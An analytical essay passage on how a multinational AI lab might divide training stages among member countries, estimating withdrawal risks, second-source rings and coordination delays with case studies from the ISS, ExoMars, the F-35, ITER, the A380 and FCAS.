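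The lab can check its answers with a drill. C's team steps back for two weeks while D's people train a small model from the files in custody, without calling anyone. The drill would reveal undocumented steps and expired passwords at little cost. It would also correct optimism like that of British planners in 1944, who expected a far smaller bomb programme than they eventually needed. It would reveal less about running 100,000 chips, because D can't practise that on a small model.

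### Leaving, threatening and slowing down

A member that leaves can use its choke point only once. The others then start rebuilding the missing stage, and each month they would concede less to get it back. Threatening to leave can be more useful to a government, because it can repeat the threat before every budget round.

A rough calculation shows how much such a threat might be worth. Suppose the example lab spends $100 million a month and the members share the cost equally. If C leaves and pretraining stops for 12 months, the other four spend $960 million on a lab that can't produce a new base model. This is an upper limit on their loss, because some of that money would still buy useful work. C could ask for any concession that would cost them less than the stoppage. If D could take over in seven months instead of 18, the stoppage would last one month and the limit would fall to $80 million,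 so a second source weakens C's bargaining position even if C never leaves.

C would also lose its own investment, so the others may suspect a bluff. They would be less sure of this if C's government faced an election, because it might gain more at home from a quarrel with its partners than from a model that is two years away.

Slowing down is the hardest of the three to deal with. C can deliver a base model eight weeks late and blame a fault in B's software, and the others may never find out whether that was true. Contracts can set deadlines, but large training runs also run late for honest reasons. A delay does the same damage whatever the motive. Russia delayed an essential part of the International Space Station in the 1990s because it was short of money, and the United States had to plan around the gap just as it would have for a deliberate delay.

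### How often the example lab would lose a stage

If each stage has one owner and no second source, any member's departure stops a stage. The chance of losing at least one stage within five years is therefore 64%, the chance that at least one member leaves.

The lab could give every stage a second source. A and B can both run data, B and C training systems, C and D pretraining, D and E post-training, and E and A evaluation. The members then form a ring in which each pair of neighbours shares one stage, so the lab loses a stage only if two neighbours both leave.

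Write *q* for each member's 18.5% chance of leaving within five years and *s* for its 81.5% chance of staying. There are three possibilities to consider:

- If no member or only one leaves, every stage still has someone to run it.
- Exactly two members leave with probability 10*q*²*s*³, or about 18.5%, because there are ten possible pairs. Five of the ten pairs are neighbours, so the lab loses a stage in half of these cases, which is 9.2%.
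- Three or more members leave with probability 4.7%. Any three members of a ring of five include two neighbours, so the lab always loses a stage.

The total is 9.2% + 4.7% ≈ 14%.

The ring reduces the risk proportionally less in unstable coalitions, which most need second sources. If each member has a 2% chance of leaving each year, the risk falls from 40% to about 4%. At 8% a year, it falls only from 88% to 39%, because the second source has often left as well.

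The 14% figure is calculated as if the lab does nothing after the first departure. If the lab can train a new second source within a year, the risk falls by about half, since the remaining owner would have to leave during that year. But the calculation also treats departures as independent. In the ring, C and D are each other's backup for pretraining, and if both depend on the same ally for their defence, one threat from that ally could remove both. The lab should pair countries that are unlikely to leave for the same reason, even if another pairing would be technically more convenient.

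The ring also weakens secrecy. Each member now knows two stages, so a departure leaks 40% of the lab's secrets instead of 20%. Keeping a second team's skills current also costs money.

Mixed teams have so many backups that a single departure almost never removes a piece of knowledge altogether. The remaining members lose a secret with five holders only if all five come from the departing member, which supplies 20 of the team's 100 people. If the lab chose the holders without regard to nationality, the probability is

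20/100 × 19/99 × 18/98 × 17/97 × 16/96 ≈ 0.0002,

or 0.02%. If the lab had 1,000 such secrets, a departure would on average cost it a fifth of one.

The same five holders make a leak likely, however. Each extra holder makes loss less likely and leakage more likely.

| Who knows the secret | Chance that it leaks when one member leaves | Chance that the others lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
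| Two people in a mixed team | 36% | 3.8% |
| Three people in a mixed team | 49% | 0.7% |
| Five people in a mixed team | 68% | 0.02% |
| Only the country that owns the stage | 20% | 20% |
| Two countries in the ring | 40% | None |

Going from one holder to two raises the risk of a leak by 16 percentage points and lowers the risk of loss by 16 points. Going from two to five raises the risk of a leak by another 32 points but lowers the risk of loss by fewer than four. For a secret that the lab badly wants to keep, two or three holders look like enough, as long as they come from different countries. Even that may be too many for a fact that fits in a file, such as the data mixture, because the lab could keep a copy in case everyone who knew it left. The case for more holders is strongest for skills that nobody has written down.

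Mixed teams do not eliminate choke points, however. If C withdraws all its nationals, each team still has 80 of its 100 people, but C may also own the building, the power supply or the chips. The host country can refuse visas, or it can bar foreigners from a model, as the US government did in June 2026. A mixed lab should therefore apply the test to its sites and machines, and to the country whose law covers them.

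### The International Space Station

The International Space Station comes close to one stage per country. Futurism's *Does NASA really need Russia to keep the ISS in orbit?* describes the basic division, in which the United States supplies power and life support and Russia supplies propulsion. Thin air at the Station's altitude slowly drags it down, so it needs an occasional push back up, called a reboost. Russia mostly does this with Progress, its uncrewed cargo spacecraft. Russian thrusters also help keep the Station pointing the right way.

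NASA knew about this dependence before anyone lived on the Station. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) describes how Russia's funding problems delayed the service module, and gives NASA's estimate that protecting the project against Russian non-performance would cost $1.2 billion. NASA had a stopgap control module built, but put it in storage when the Russian module reached orbit in 2000 and the stopgap no longer seemed necessary.

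Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States imposed sanctions. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, warned that the International Space Station could fall out of orbit without Russian help. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024 but gave no exact date.

Russia stayed and later committed to remain until 2028. In July 2026 the two countries agreed to run the Station together through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Both had practical reasons to stay. The Russian part of the Station draws power from the American part, and Russia had no other station for its cosmonauts. NASA had no proven way to maintain the Station's orbit alone. In the month of Borisov's announcement, the agencies agreed to carry some of each other's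 crew, so that both would still have someone aboard if either side's spacecraft were grounded.

Rogozin's threat was less immediate than it sounded. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) puts the planned descent at nearly three years, because it relies on natural drag for much of the way. NASA would therefore have had some time to find another way to raise the orbit, but much less to find another way to avoid debris.

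NASA's first attempt at an alternative shows why a lab should test its second sources. EurAsian Times' *NASA-Roscosmos Tiff* reported that in June 2022 Cygnus, an American cargo spacecraft, tried to raise the orbit but stopped after five seconds. A few days earlier, a Russian Progress had fired its engines for four and a half minutes to move the Station away from debris. Cygnus succeeded later that month with a burn of about five minutes. SpaceX's Dragon raised the orbit in November 2024, and in September 2025 another Dragon, carrying extra engines and fuel for the purpose, began a series of reboosts. That was about three and a half years after Rogozin's warning, even though the spacecraft already existed when he gave it.

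These tests gave NASA a second source for reboosts, which are scheduled pushes, but the Station's angle needs regular adjustment. In 2024 the NASA Office of Inspector General still described the Station's propulsion as reliant on Russia, including for keeping it at the right angle. An AI lab could similarly overestimate its backup if D proved that it could finish one of C's training runs and everyone concluded that D could take over pretraining.

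A backup may also be too small. When a Russian crew capsule lost its coolant in December 2022, three people needed another way home in an emergency. NASA and its partners worked out that a Dragon could take one extra passenger, without a helmet or the usual seat restraints, which left no room for the other two. Roscosmos eventually sent an empty replacement capsule.

Bringing the Station down at the end of its life also depends on Russia. NASA and its partners originally planned to use three Russian Progress spacecraft to steer it into the Pacific, but decided that these would not give enough control. In June 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle for $843 million, excluding launch, and two Progress spacecraft would still assist it. The schedule allows about five and a half years for the vehicle, while the inspector general found that comparable NASA programmes had averaged eight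 and a half. If the vehicle is late, Russia will have to keep the Station in orbit in the meantime.

The partners were also slow to decide who would do what in an emergency. Their 2016 plan for bringing the Station down early did not assign the tasks. The 2023 revision still did not specify who would supply the propellant, and the two agencies signed an agreement on roles only in July 2024. An AI lab's exit plan could have the same fault if it assigns pretraining to "the members." It should specify which team will take over and who will pay for the machines while that team learns the job.

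### ExoMars

ExoMars is a European project to land a rover on Mars and drill for traces of past life. Its history shows what happens when a partner that supplies essential parts leaves. NASA was the main partner at first but withdrew in 2012 for lack of money. The European Space Agency (ESA) then turned to Russia, which was to supply the rocket, most of the landing system, some scientific instruments and the small radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm at night.

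The rover, Rosalind Franklin, had passed its final reviews and was due to launch in September 2022. That March, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, ESA suspended its cooperation with Russia on the mission. ESA ended the cooperation in July, which left Europe with a finished rover and no way to get it to Mars.

ESA had to replace more than the rocket. In 2024 it signed a €522 million contract with Thales Alenia Space to lead the rebuilding of the mission. In 2025 Airbus in Britain got the job of building a new landing platform, and a British-led team supplied an instrument to replace a Russian one. NASA rejoined and agreed to provide the launch, the heaters and the engines that slow the lander. The choice of heaters limited the choice of rocket, because the heaters used American radioactive material and so had to be launched from the United States. A lab can easily miss such links when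 it lists its stages separately. If another member took over pretraining, for example, it might need a different kind of chip, and then much of the training software would have to be rewritten.

In 2026 the project was working towards a launch in late 2028 and a landing in 2030. That is a delay of about six years for a rover that was ready to go. Part of the delay is specific to Mars, since good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months and a project that just misses one has to wait for the next. An AI lab wouldn't have that constraint, but a base model loses its value much faster than a rover does. After a delay of six years, or even two, the model wouldn't be worth finishing.

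ESA also replaced one partner that could stop the rover with another. NASA was a friendlier partner than Russia, but it had already left the project once. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that put NASA's contribution in doubt, and NASA did not confirm it until November.

### Turkey and the F-35

Losing a partner did much less damage to the F-35 programme. Turkey joined in 2002 as a junior partner and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft. In July 2019 the United States removed it for buying the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. At the time, Turkish firms made 1,005 parts for the aircraft and its engine, some of which had only one supplier, according to GAO.

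The Pentagon told the programme to find other suppliers and to stop placing orders in Turkey after March 2020. By December 2019 the programme had found a new supplier for every part, although about 15 parts were still not being made fast enough. Lockheed expected it to take more than a year to set up the new suppliers, partly because their parts had to pass tests before going into an aircraft.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) reports that by December 2020, 17 months after Turkey's removal, new sources had qualified for 95% of the aircraft parts but only 76% of the engine parts. Inside Defense later reported that each of the 188 engine parts had at least one qualified source, and that 3% of the backup parts were still waiting for full approval.

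The programme estimated that establishing the new suppliers would cost $108 million, or about $107,000 a part, but it had not yet negotiated this with them. When the Pentagon announced the removal, its chief buyer, Ellen Lord, had spoken of $500 million to $600 million. The two figures may not cover the same work, and neither includes any higher prices that the new suppliers might charge. The programme's estimate is less than 0.03% of the F-35's total acquisition cost of nearly $398 billion, and even $600 million is only about 0.15%.

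Time mattered more than money in replacing Turkey's parts. The United States expelled Turkey from the partnership but kept accepting its parts for aircraft due for delivery through 2022. The other partners could therefore continue production for about three years, and most replacements took one to two. The programme expected no harm to production as long as the Turkish parts kept coming, and Turkish firms wanted to complete their contracts. An angrier government might have stopped the deliveries at once. Any delay the removal caused is also hard to isolate, because the programme already had trouble with its suppliers, and monthly parts shortages had risen from 875 to more than 8,000 in the year before the removal.

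Turkey's work was also unusually easy to hand over. *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that it made up an estimated 6% or 7% of the total. Turkish Aerospace Industries was the second source for the centre fuselage, one of the largest items. Most of the work was making specified parts that other firms could test. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab would be cleaned text in an agreed format. Pretraining is closer to the Station's propulsion, which someone has to operate as well as build.

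### Whether mutual dependence keeps members in

Some would argue that the lab should not add second sources, provided that each member controls a choke point. If every member needs the others, none can leave without losing work it depends on, and each backup makes it safer to quarrel. But Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that dependence gives power to whichever side needs the other less. Mutual dependence would then deter members from quarrelling or leaving only if they needed one another about equally.

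The Space Station is the best evidence for this view. Five agencies have shared it since 1998, and none has left. If each had a 4% chance of leaving every year, as in the example lab, the probability of no departures over those roughly 140 agency-years would be about 0.3%. Either the partners were more committed than the example assumes, or the project made leaving unusually unattractive. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result, since Russia and the United States both stayed despite falling out badly over almost everything else.

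ExoMars is evidence against the idea that partners who need each other equally will stay together. Europe supplied the rover and Russia the lander, so they depended on each other almost equally, but ESA still suspended the partnership within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and ended it that July. NASA had left ten years earlier for budget reasons unrelated to how much the partners needed each other. On the F-35, the dependence was lopsided. Turkey stood to lose its aircraft and billions of dollars of work, but bought the Russian S-400 anyway. The United States, which faced a manageable supply problem, expelled Turkey from the program.

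Turkey's losses may yet lead it to reconsider. On 1 December 2026 President Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. The State Department told Newdick that the American position had not changed and that the law forbids the sale while Turkey has the system. Even if Turkey does give up the S-400s, the pressure will have taken more than seven years to work, and an AI lab could not wait that long for a member to reconsider.

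A plausible explanation for the difference is that the Station was already running with people from both sides aboard, so leaving would have meant giving up something each government was using. ExoMars offered only a landing the following year, and governments give up future benefits more easily. This explanation is fitted to only a few cases, and in two of them the remaining partners expelled a member. None of these projects had a member that held a choke point, walked out and let the others fail.

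If the explanation is right, mutual dependence would protect an AI lab poorly in its first years, when it has spent a great deal but has no model yet. It might protect the lab better once ministries and companies use the model every day. But governments can copy a model's weights, unlike a space station, so a member that leaves with the latest model can keep running it for a year or more while its former partners look for a new pretraining team. The deterrent would be stronger if no member could run the model alone, for example because the lab had divided custody of the weights.

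Leicht would use the same logic against a country outside the lab. The project would need millions of American-designed chips, and Washington could block their sale. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond by restricting the chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that American developers need. Leicht calls this highly risky and also writes that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds" the current US administration, which is a good argument against relying on the shield. Leicht answers that it would work partly through Nvidia, the main chip designer, which would lose business and could lobby for the sales to continue. That is reasonable, but it makes the lab's survival depend on a foreign company's influence in Washington.

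The test should include outside suppliers for this reason. Chips that the lab has already installed would keep working for years after an export ban, giving the members time to respond, but the lab could lose access to coding agents much faster. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work in a frontier lab by 2027, and a new lab would have to rent them from American companies until it had built its own. The order of June 2026 gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. Even a lab with two owners for every stage could lose the agents that do much of its work in an afternoon, and its best backup would be an older model running on its own machines.

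## Estimating the cost of coordination

A second source is useful only when a member stops work, but coordination costs money every week, even if all the members are loyal and competent. With one stage per country, most of the cost arises at the boundaries between stages. Parts don't fit, members argue over who should pay for a change, and work is assigned by nationality instead of skill. Mixed teams have fewer such boundaries, but security clearances, second languages, unequal pay and rules that stop colleagues from discussing a problem they share add small costs throughout the day.

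The British defence economist Keith Hartley reported a rule of thumb for joint military aircraft projects, in which development cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of partner countries and duration with the cube root. As a first guess, then, a lab with five members would spend about 2.24 times as much on a project as one country would. Split equally, that is 45% of the cost of building alone (2.24 divided by 5), so each member would still save money. But the project would take about 1.71 times as long, so a model that one country could finish in 12 months would take more than 20.

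The rule is based on a few aircraft, and nobody can observe what any of them would have cost if one country had built it alone. It also doesn't account for how the partners organised the work, which a lab's founders can choose.

### How ITER divides a reactor

ITER is the largest attempt so far to assemble one machine from national contributions. The European Union has a five-elevenths share, and the other six members, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, have one eleventh each. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026) reports that the members supply about 90% of the machine as components instead of money.

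Each ITER member has a domestic agency that hires companies to make its parts. The central ITER Organization specifies and assembles the parts, and the members pay for that work in cash, as EU Monitor explains. A Procurement Arrangement authorises each package of work. Its annexes contain common rules on quality, schedules, data and design changes, according to ITER, so the arrangement serves much the same purpose as the module agreements an AI lab would need.

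ITER's members joined partly to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they split many of the systems among themselves rather than simply taking one each. ITER (2020) describes every member as involved in essentially every system. Korea and Europe both make sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. One module of the reactor's core combines parts from three members, according to ITER's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track*. This spreads experience, but every extra supplier adds another boundary where parts have to match. An AI lab would probably face the same pressure to split stages, because a country that got only evaluation would soon ask for a share of pretraining.

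Design changes are awkward at ITER because each member receives a fixed amount of credit for its contribution. If the central designers alter a part after a member has agreed to make it, somebody has to decide whether the member gets more credit for the extra work. ITER adjusts the credit values every year to reflect change requests (ITER, 2025).

In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed lining the reactor chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, which meant that the reactor would need 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the gas with microwaves. The European Court of Auditors reports that Europe's agency offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash, partly to strengthen European industry in this technology. The offer was reasonable, but it meant that changing the wall material also involved negotiating budgets and industrial policy.

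Reviewers had criticised ITER's management long before this. An independent team warned in 2013 that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The team's 11 recommendations included appointing a new director-general and cutting the number of senior managers at the centre by at least half. The members' council accepted all of them in February 2014, according to ITER (2014). GAO found that the US Department of Energy could not set a firm cost and schedule even for its own one-eleventh share of the project, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. The next director-general, Bernard Bigot, obtained a central reserve fund for design changes, so engineers no longer had to find a member willing to pay for each one.

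### The vacuum vessel

ITER's best-known fault is in the vacuum vessel, which consists of nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each that workers have to weld together in a deep pit. In May 2022 they lowered the first complete module into place, but the edges of the sectors deviated too far from the specification for the welding machines. The engineers considered correcting the fault inside the pit with custom-made joining plates. They found too little room for the tools, so they took the module out and dismantled it.

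ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* estimated that repairing two of the three sectors then on site would require adding about 24 kilograms of metal to each. The third would require about 400 kilograms, less than a thousandth of a sector's weight.

*Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* (Noh, 2025) traces the fault to the order of the work. The manufacturers cut the edges on the separate segments of each sector and then welded the segments together, without allowing for the shrinkage that welding causes. A single national manufacturer could have made the same mistake. The use of suppliers in different countries does not seem to have been the cause, since the first three sectors all came from Korea, and the European ones deviated too because both suppliers used the same welding techniques.

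The division of labour probably made the mistake more expensive, because two suppliers repeated it and repairs had to be done in Korea, Italy and France. In *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues put the delay from dismantling the module at about three years, but the vessel was only part of the reason. Engineers had also found corrosion in the thermal shield's cooling pipes, which they could not have repaired with the module in the pit.

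An AI lab could make the same kind of mistake if C judged its base model by its own tests and D began serious post-training only after the main run finished. A module agreement should guard against this by requiring early delivery of a small model.

### ITER's new schedule

In mid-2024 the ITER Organization proposed that the reactor start research operations in 2034, instead of producing a first plasma, or hot charged gas, in 2025. The two milestones are not equivalent, so the nine years between them don't measure the delay. Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, describes the old target as a brief, low-energy test with some key components still missing. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel that matters most, moved four years, from 2035 to 2039.

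ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the extra cost at about €5 billion and admitted that the earlier planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). The European auditors report that Europe's bill rose by about €4.2 billion in 2024 prices, to €25.8 billion. If the other members' bills rose in proportion, the total increase would be more than €9 billion, so the two estimates probably cover different costs. The pandemic, faulty components and a halt ordered by the French nuclear regulator all contributed to the delay, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole overrun to coordination between countries.

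In June 2024 the council let the project use the new plan but did not formally approve it. In November the council endorsed the overall approach. The auditors warn that ITER's founding agreement expires in 2042, while the new plan runs to 2059, so the members will have to agree to extend the agreement. A project that depends on unanimous governments can follow a working schedule for years even though no one has promised to fund all of it.

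The ITER Organization has since cut module assembly time from 18 months to about six and a half. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last of the nine sectors reached the site this autumn. Workers installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November, about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). National contributions can therefore work well once the suppliers have learned the job. An AI lab would have less chance to learn through repetition, because it changes its recipe with every model, while ITER's nine modules are nearly identical.

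### The wiring of the A380

The A380 is a better example of parts that failed to match because two sites worked differently. Airbus assembled this double-decker airliner in Toulouse from sections made in its four member countries. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed much of it with version 4 of the design program CATIA, while Toulouse used version 5. Version 5 was a rewrite of the program, and designs did not transfer cleanly between the two versions.

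The Hamburg plant sent bundles of wires ready to install. When mechanics in Toulouse tried to fit them, some were too short to follow the route through the fuselage. Airbus had to bring in German staff and redo much of the wiring by hand, which was slow because each airline had ordered a different cabin.

Airbus announced delays to the A380 in 2005, in June 2006 and again that October, for a total of about two years. Shares in its parent company, EADS, fell by about a quarter on the day after the June announcement, and the heads of both companies resigned within weeks. In October 2006 EADS expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007.

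The software was only part of the explanation. EADS blamed the late introduction of a shared three-dimensional model of the wiring, and staff who were still learning to use it. Managers also took a long time to admit how serious the problem was. Still, Hamburg and Toulouse could each have built good wiring by their own methods, and with common tools they would have found out much earlier that the pieces did not fit.

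Airbus had merged its national companies into a single firm in 2001, so common ownership had not been enough to make the sites work alike. In February 2007 it announced a reorganisation called Power8, which included 10,000 job cuts. The plan replaced national centres with four cross-border ones, each responsible for a large part of the aircraft, such as the wings or the fuselage. EADS also stopped having two chief executives, one French and one German. For its next airliner, the A350, Airbus required its sites and main suppliers to work from one digital model.

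This history weakens the case for Airbus as a model for AI. Tan and colleagues cite the division of work by country as part of Airbus's success and mention the A380's failure only in passing. When the division of work broke down, Airbus kept its factories where they were but gave authority to cross-border teams.

In AI, the equivalent precaution would be for all the members to share one code repository, one tokenizer and one set of training software. Coding agents can translate programs between systems much more cheaply than Airbus could redraw its wiring, but mismatches would still be a danger because, unlike Airbus's short cables, they may be invisible. For instance, two versions of the training software might round numbers slightly differently, and a model that trained well on one could become unstable on the other with no obvious cause.

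### The fight over a joint fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to develop a new fighter and the drones and networks to go with it, and Spain joined in 2019. France and Germany abandoned the $115bn programme (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*) before incompatible parts could become a problem.

France's Dassault was supposed to lead the fighter's development. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it held two of the three national shares. Dassault argued that it could not lead if its partners could outvote it and it could not choose its own suppliers. Airbus did not want to become a subcontractor on an aircraft that Germany and Spain were largely paying for. This dispute delayed one development contract by more than a year, until December 2022. In 2025 German media reported that Dassault wanted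 about 80% of the work on the fighter.

Germany and France gave up their joint fighter in June 2026, just before the Berlin air show. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* reports that Airbus and Dassault had agreed to the project at the same event eight years earlier. Rose (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, blames the rivalry between the two companies. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) reports that the partners had spent €4 billion without building a prototype.

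The quarrel then spread to the Eurodrone, a joint European drone. In July Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, accused Airbus of trying to exclude his company from the project (Singsit, *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project*, 2026). By late October Airbus was looking at the rival fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026).

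Differing requirements added to the rivalry, since France needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not. France had left an earlier joint fighter project in 1985 after similar arguments over design and leadership. The remaining partners built that aircraft, the Eurofighter, with final assembly lines in four countries, although a single line would have been cheaper.

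Dividing work by country is easiest when the members are good at different things. It is harder when their skills overlap, as with Dassault and Airbus, which could both design a fighter and both wanted to. An AI lab that follows the advice to give every stage a second source creates this overlap. If D is good enough to take over pretraining from C, D's government will ask why C has it. The members could settle this by holding an open competition to lead pretraining for each model, but C would then have to accept the risk of losing a stage that its voters had paid for.

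### Conway's law and mirroring

The programmer Melvin Conway offered a general explanation for such problems in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), arguing that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If two teams rarely talk, the parts they build will connect simply or badly. In his example, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five steps and the second in three.

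Researchers later tested a version of this idea called the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that the ties between people in a project will match the technical links between its parts. In a test published in 2012, Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak compared pairs of programs that did the same job, one from a company whose developers worked closely together and one from a scattered open-source community. In every pair, the community's program was more modular, so a change in one part was less likely to affect others.

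This is good evidence for mirroring, but it does not show the direction of causation. A scattered group may make its program modular, or people may join open-source projects mainly when the program is already easy to divide. The sample was also small.

The 2010 version of Lyra Colfer and Baldwin's review of the wider literature covered 102 studies and found support for mirroring in 69% of them. The support was strongest within single firms, weaker between firms and weakest in open collaborations, where people with few formal ties often built closely connected parts. Those contributors could usually all see the current state of the whole design. A secret lab with five national modules would lack both the close ties of a firm and the openness of such a community.

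The way a project is organised can affect the quality of the product as well as its design. In 2008, Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili tried to predict which components of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail often, using only facts about the organisation, such as how many engineers had worked on a component and how many of them had left. About 85% of the components they flagged were failure-prone, and they flagged about 85% of all the failure-prone components. Predictions based on measures of the code itself were less accurate. Vista was a single product from one company, so these figures may not carry over to other projects.

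For an AI lab, mirroring suggests that the model's design would gradually come to match the way the treaty divides the work. Researchers would avoid methods that need two countries to change something at once, even if those methods were better. A step like Olmo 3's midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training, could disappear because no country would be responsible for it.

### What distance does to research teams

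The best-known evidence on research projects that span several institutions is a 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler of 62 American projects funded by the National Science Foundation. People on projects with lead researchers at several universities coordinated their work less well and reported fewer good results than those on projects at one university. Combining several disciplines did not cause comparable harm.

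In 2007 they repeated the comparison with 491 projects from another of the foundation's programmes. The more universities a project involved, the fewer results it reported, such as new knowledge, tools and trained students. Projects with more universities also did less of the work of coordination, such as dividing responsibilities clearly and meeting in person. Statistically, this shortfall explained their poorer results, which suggests that project leaders could have avoided some of the loss by coordinating more.

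Cummings and Kiesler relied largely on what the researchers reported about their own projects. In 2013, they and two colleagues instead measured publications and citations for 549 research groups. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less if the group covered many institutions or disciplines. A lab with 500 technical staff is far larger than any of these groups, so the effect could be stronger there, although a lab can also afford full-time managers to deal with it.

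Software developers have more exact measurements of delay. James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus (2003) studied changes to telecommunications software at Lucent, which had sites in Britain, Germany and India. Changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at a single site, apparently mainly because they needed more people. By contrast, Christian Bird and colleagues (2009) found almost no difference in failure rates between Vista components built by dispersed teams and those built by teams in one place. But Microsoft's engineers shared tools, rules and an employer, and teams working on separate national modules may not.

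None of these findings isolates the effect of nationality. Cummings and Kiesler studied American projects and compared universities. Herbsleb and Mockus studied several countries, but within one company, so their result mixes the effects of distance and time zones with those of culture. The findings are therefore mostly evidence against separate sites and employers, which one stage per country always has. A mixed lab would avoid much of the difficulty if it worked in a single building, but not if it were spread over five cities.

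Günter Stahl and colleagues (2010) come closest to measuring the effect of nationality itself. They combined 108 studies covering more than 10,000 culturally diverse teams. Diverse teams had more conflict over their tasks and felt less united, but they were also more creative and more satisfied. On average these effects roughly cancelled out, and diversity made little difference to performance. However, few of the teams were backed by governments that distrusted one another.

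### What mixed teams pay every day

Pay is one cost that sharing a building does not reduce. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment near Oxford, some staff worked for the European Atomic Energy Community and others for Britain's atomic energy authority. They did similar jobs, but the British authority's employees earned far less. Those employees challenged the difference in court for years, and in 1996 European judges ruled that it was no longer justified. A lab that borrows engineers from five governments on five pay scales would risk the same dispute. A single scale avoids it, but if the scale is high enough to attract people from American companies, the engineers will earn several times as much as the officials who supervise them.

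A common language is easier to arrange, since most AI researchers already work in English. But some people will say less in meetings than they would in their own language, and the lab may not notice what it missed.

Secrecy within a team slows work more than it appears to. If each of the 95 pretraining staff outside the example lab's data-mixture compartment asks one question a fortnight, and each answer takes 20 minutes, the five people inside spend about 16 hours a week answering, or more than three hours each. The delay while engineers wait for answers, and the questions people don't bother to ask, do more harm than the time spent answering.

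Clearances may be the lab's largest day-to-day loss of working time. If the lab replaces 15% of its 500 staff each year and every recruit waits three months for a clearance, the 75 recruits lose 225 months of work, or almost 19 staff-years. If everyone also loses two hours of a 40-hour week to language problems, compartment rules and questions they can't answer directly, the lab loses another 25 staff-years. Together these losses take up 8.75% of the lab's working time, so a model that should take 365 days would take 400 (365 divided by 0.9125).

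### The delay in the example lab

With one stage per country, most of the delay comes from changes that cross a boundary. Most of the daily traffic in the dependency table is information, such as test scores, which needs no approval. Approval is needed when one country wants another to change an agreed deliverable, such as when D asks C to add reasoning examples to the base model's training.

Suppose that the lab makes 50 such changes in a year of work on one model, or about one a week. For 40 of them, the teams can do something else while they wait. The other ten stop the work, and they come one after another because each depends on the result of the last. The added delay is then

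delay = number of blocking changes × days per approval.

Most of the approval times below are guesses. A request that arrives at a random moment waits on average half the time between meetings, which is 3.5 days for a weekly meeting and about 91 days for a council that meets twice a year, as ITER's does. The costs are based on the lab's budget of $100 million a month, or about $3.3 million a day, and are again upper limits.

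| Who approves the change | Days per approval | Delay from ten blocking changes | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague in the same mixed team | 0.5 | 5 days | $16 million |
| A board of all five stages, meeting weekly | 3.5 | 35 days | $115 million |
| National agencies, in writing | 20 | 200 days | $660 million |
| A council of governments, meeting twice a year | 91 | 910 days | $3 billion |

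The last row is an extreme case, since no sensible lab would send a data mixture to ministers, and ITER doesn't send every change to its council. The third row is more worrying, because 20 days is quick for an exchange between government agencies, yet that delay would turn one year's work into more than a year and a half. At 26 days per approval, the lab would take about 1.71 times as long as a national one, the ratio Hartley's rule gives for five partners.

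Mixed teams lose 40 days, 5 to approvals and 35 to daily friction. National modules with a weekly board lose 35 days, which is almost the same. The two arrangements break even at four days per approval, so national modules lose less time only if the members can settle changes faster than that.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often the work has to stop. With five blocking changes a year, it is seven and a half days, and with 20 it is a little over two days. It also depends on who needs a clearance. If the members demand the same three-month clearance for staff in national modules, both arrangements face that delay, and the break-even point for ten changes falls to about two and a half days, which would make a weekly board too slow.

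AI agents will probably make the case for mixed teams even stronger. They can run experiments overnight and propose the next change by morning, so a lab that uses them well might reach 30 blocking changes in the time it now takes to reach ten. A weekly board would then delay the lab by 105 days. Agents can also prepare the paperwork faster, but they can't speed up agreement among five governments.

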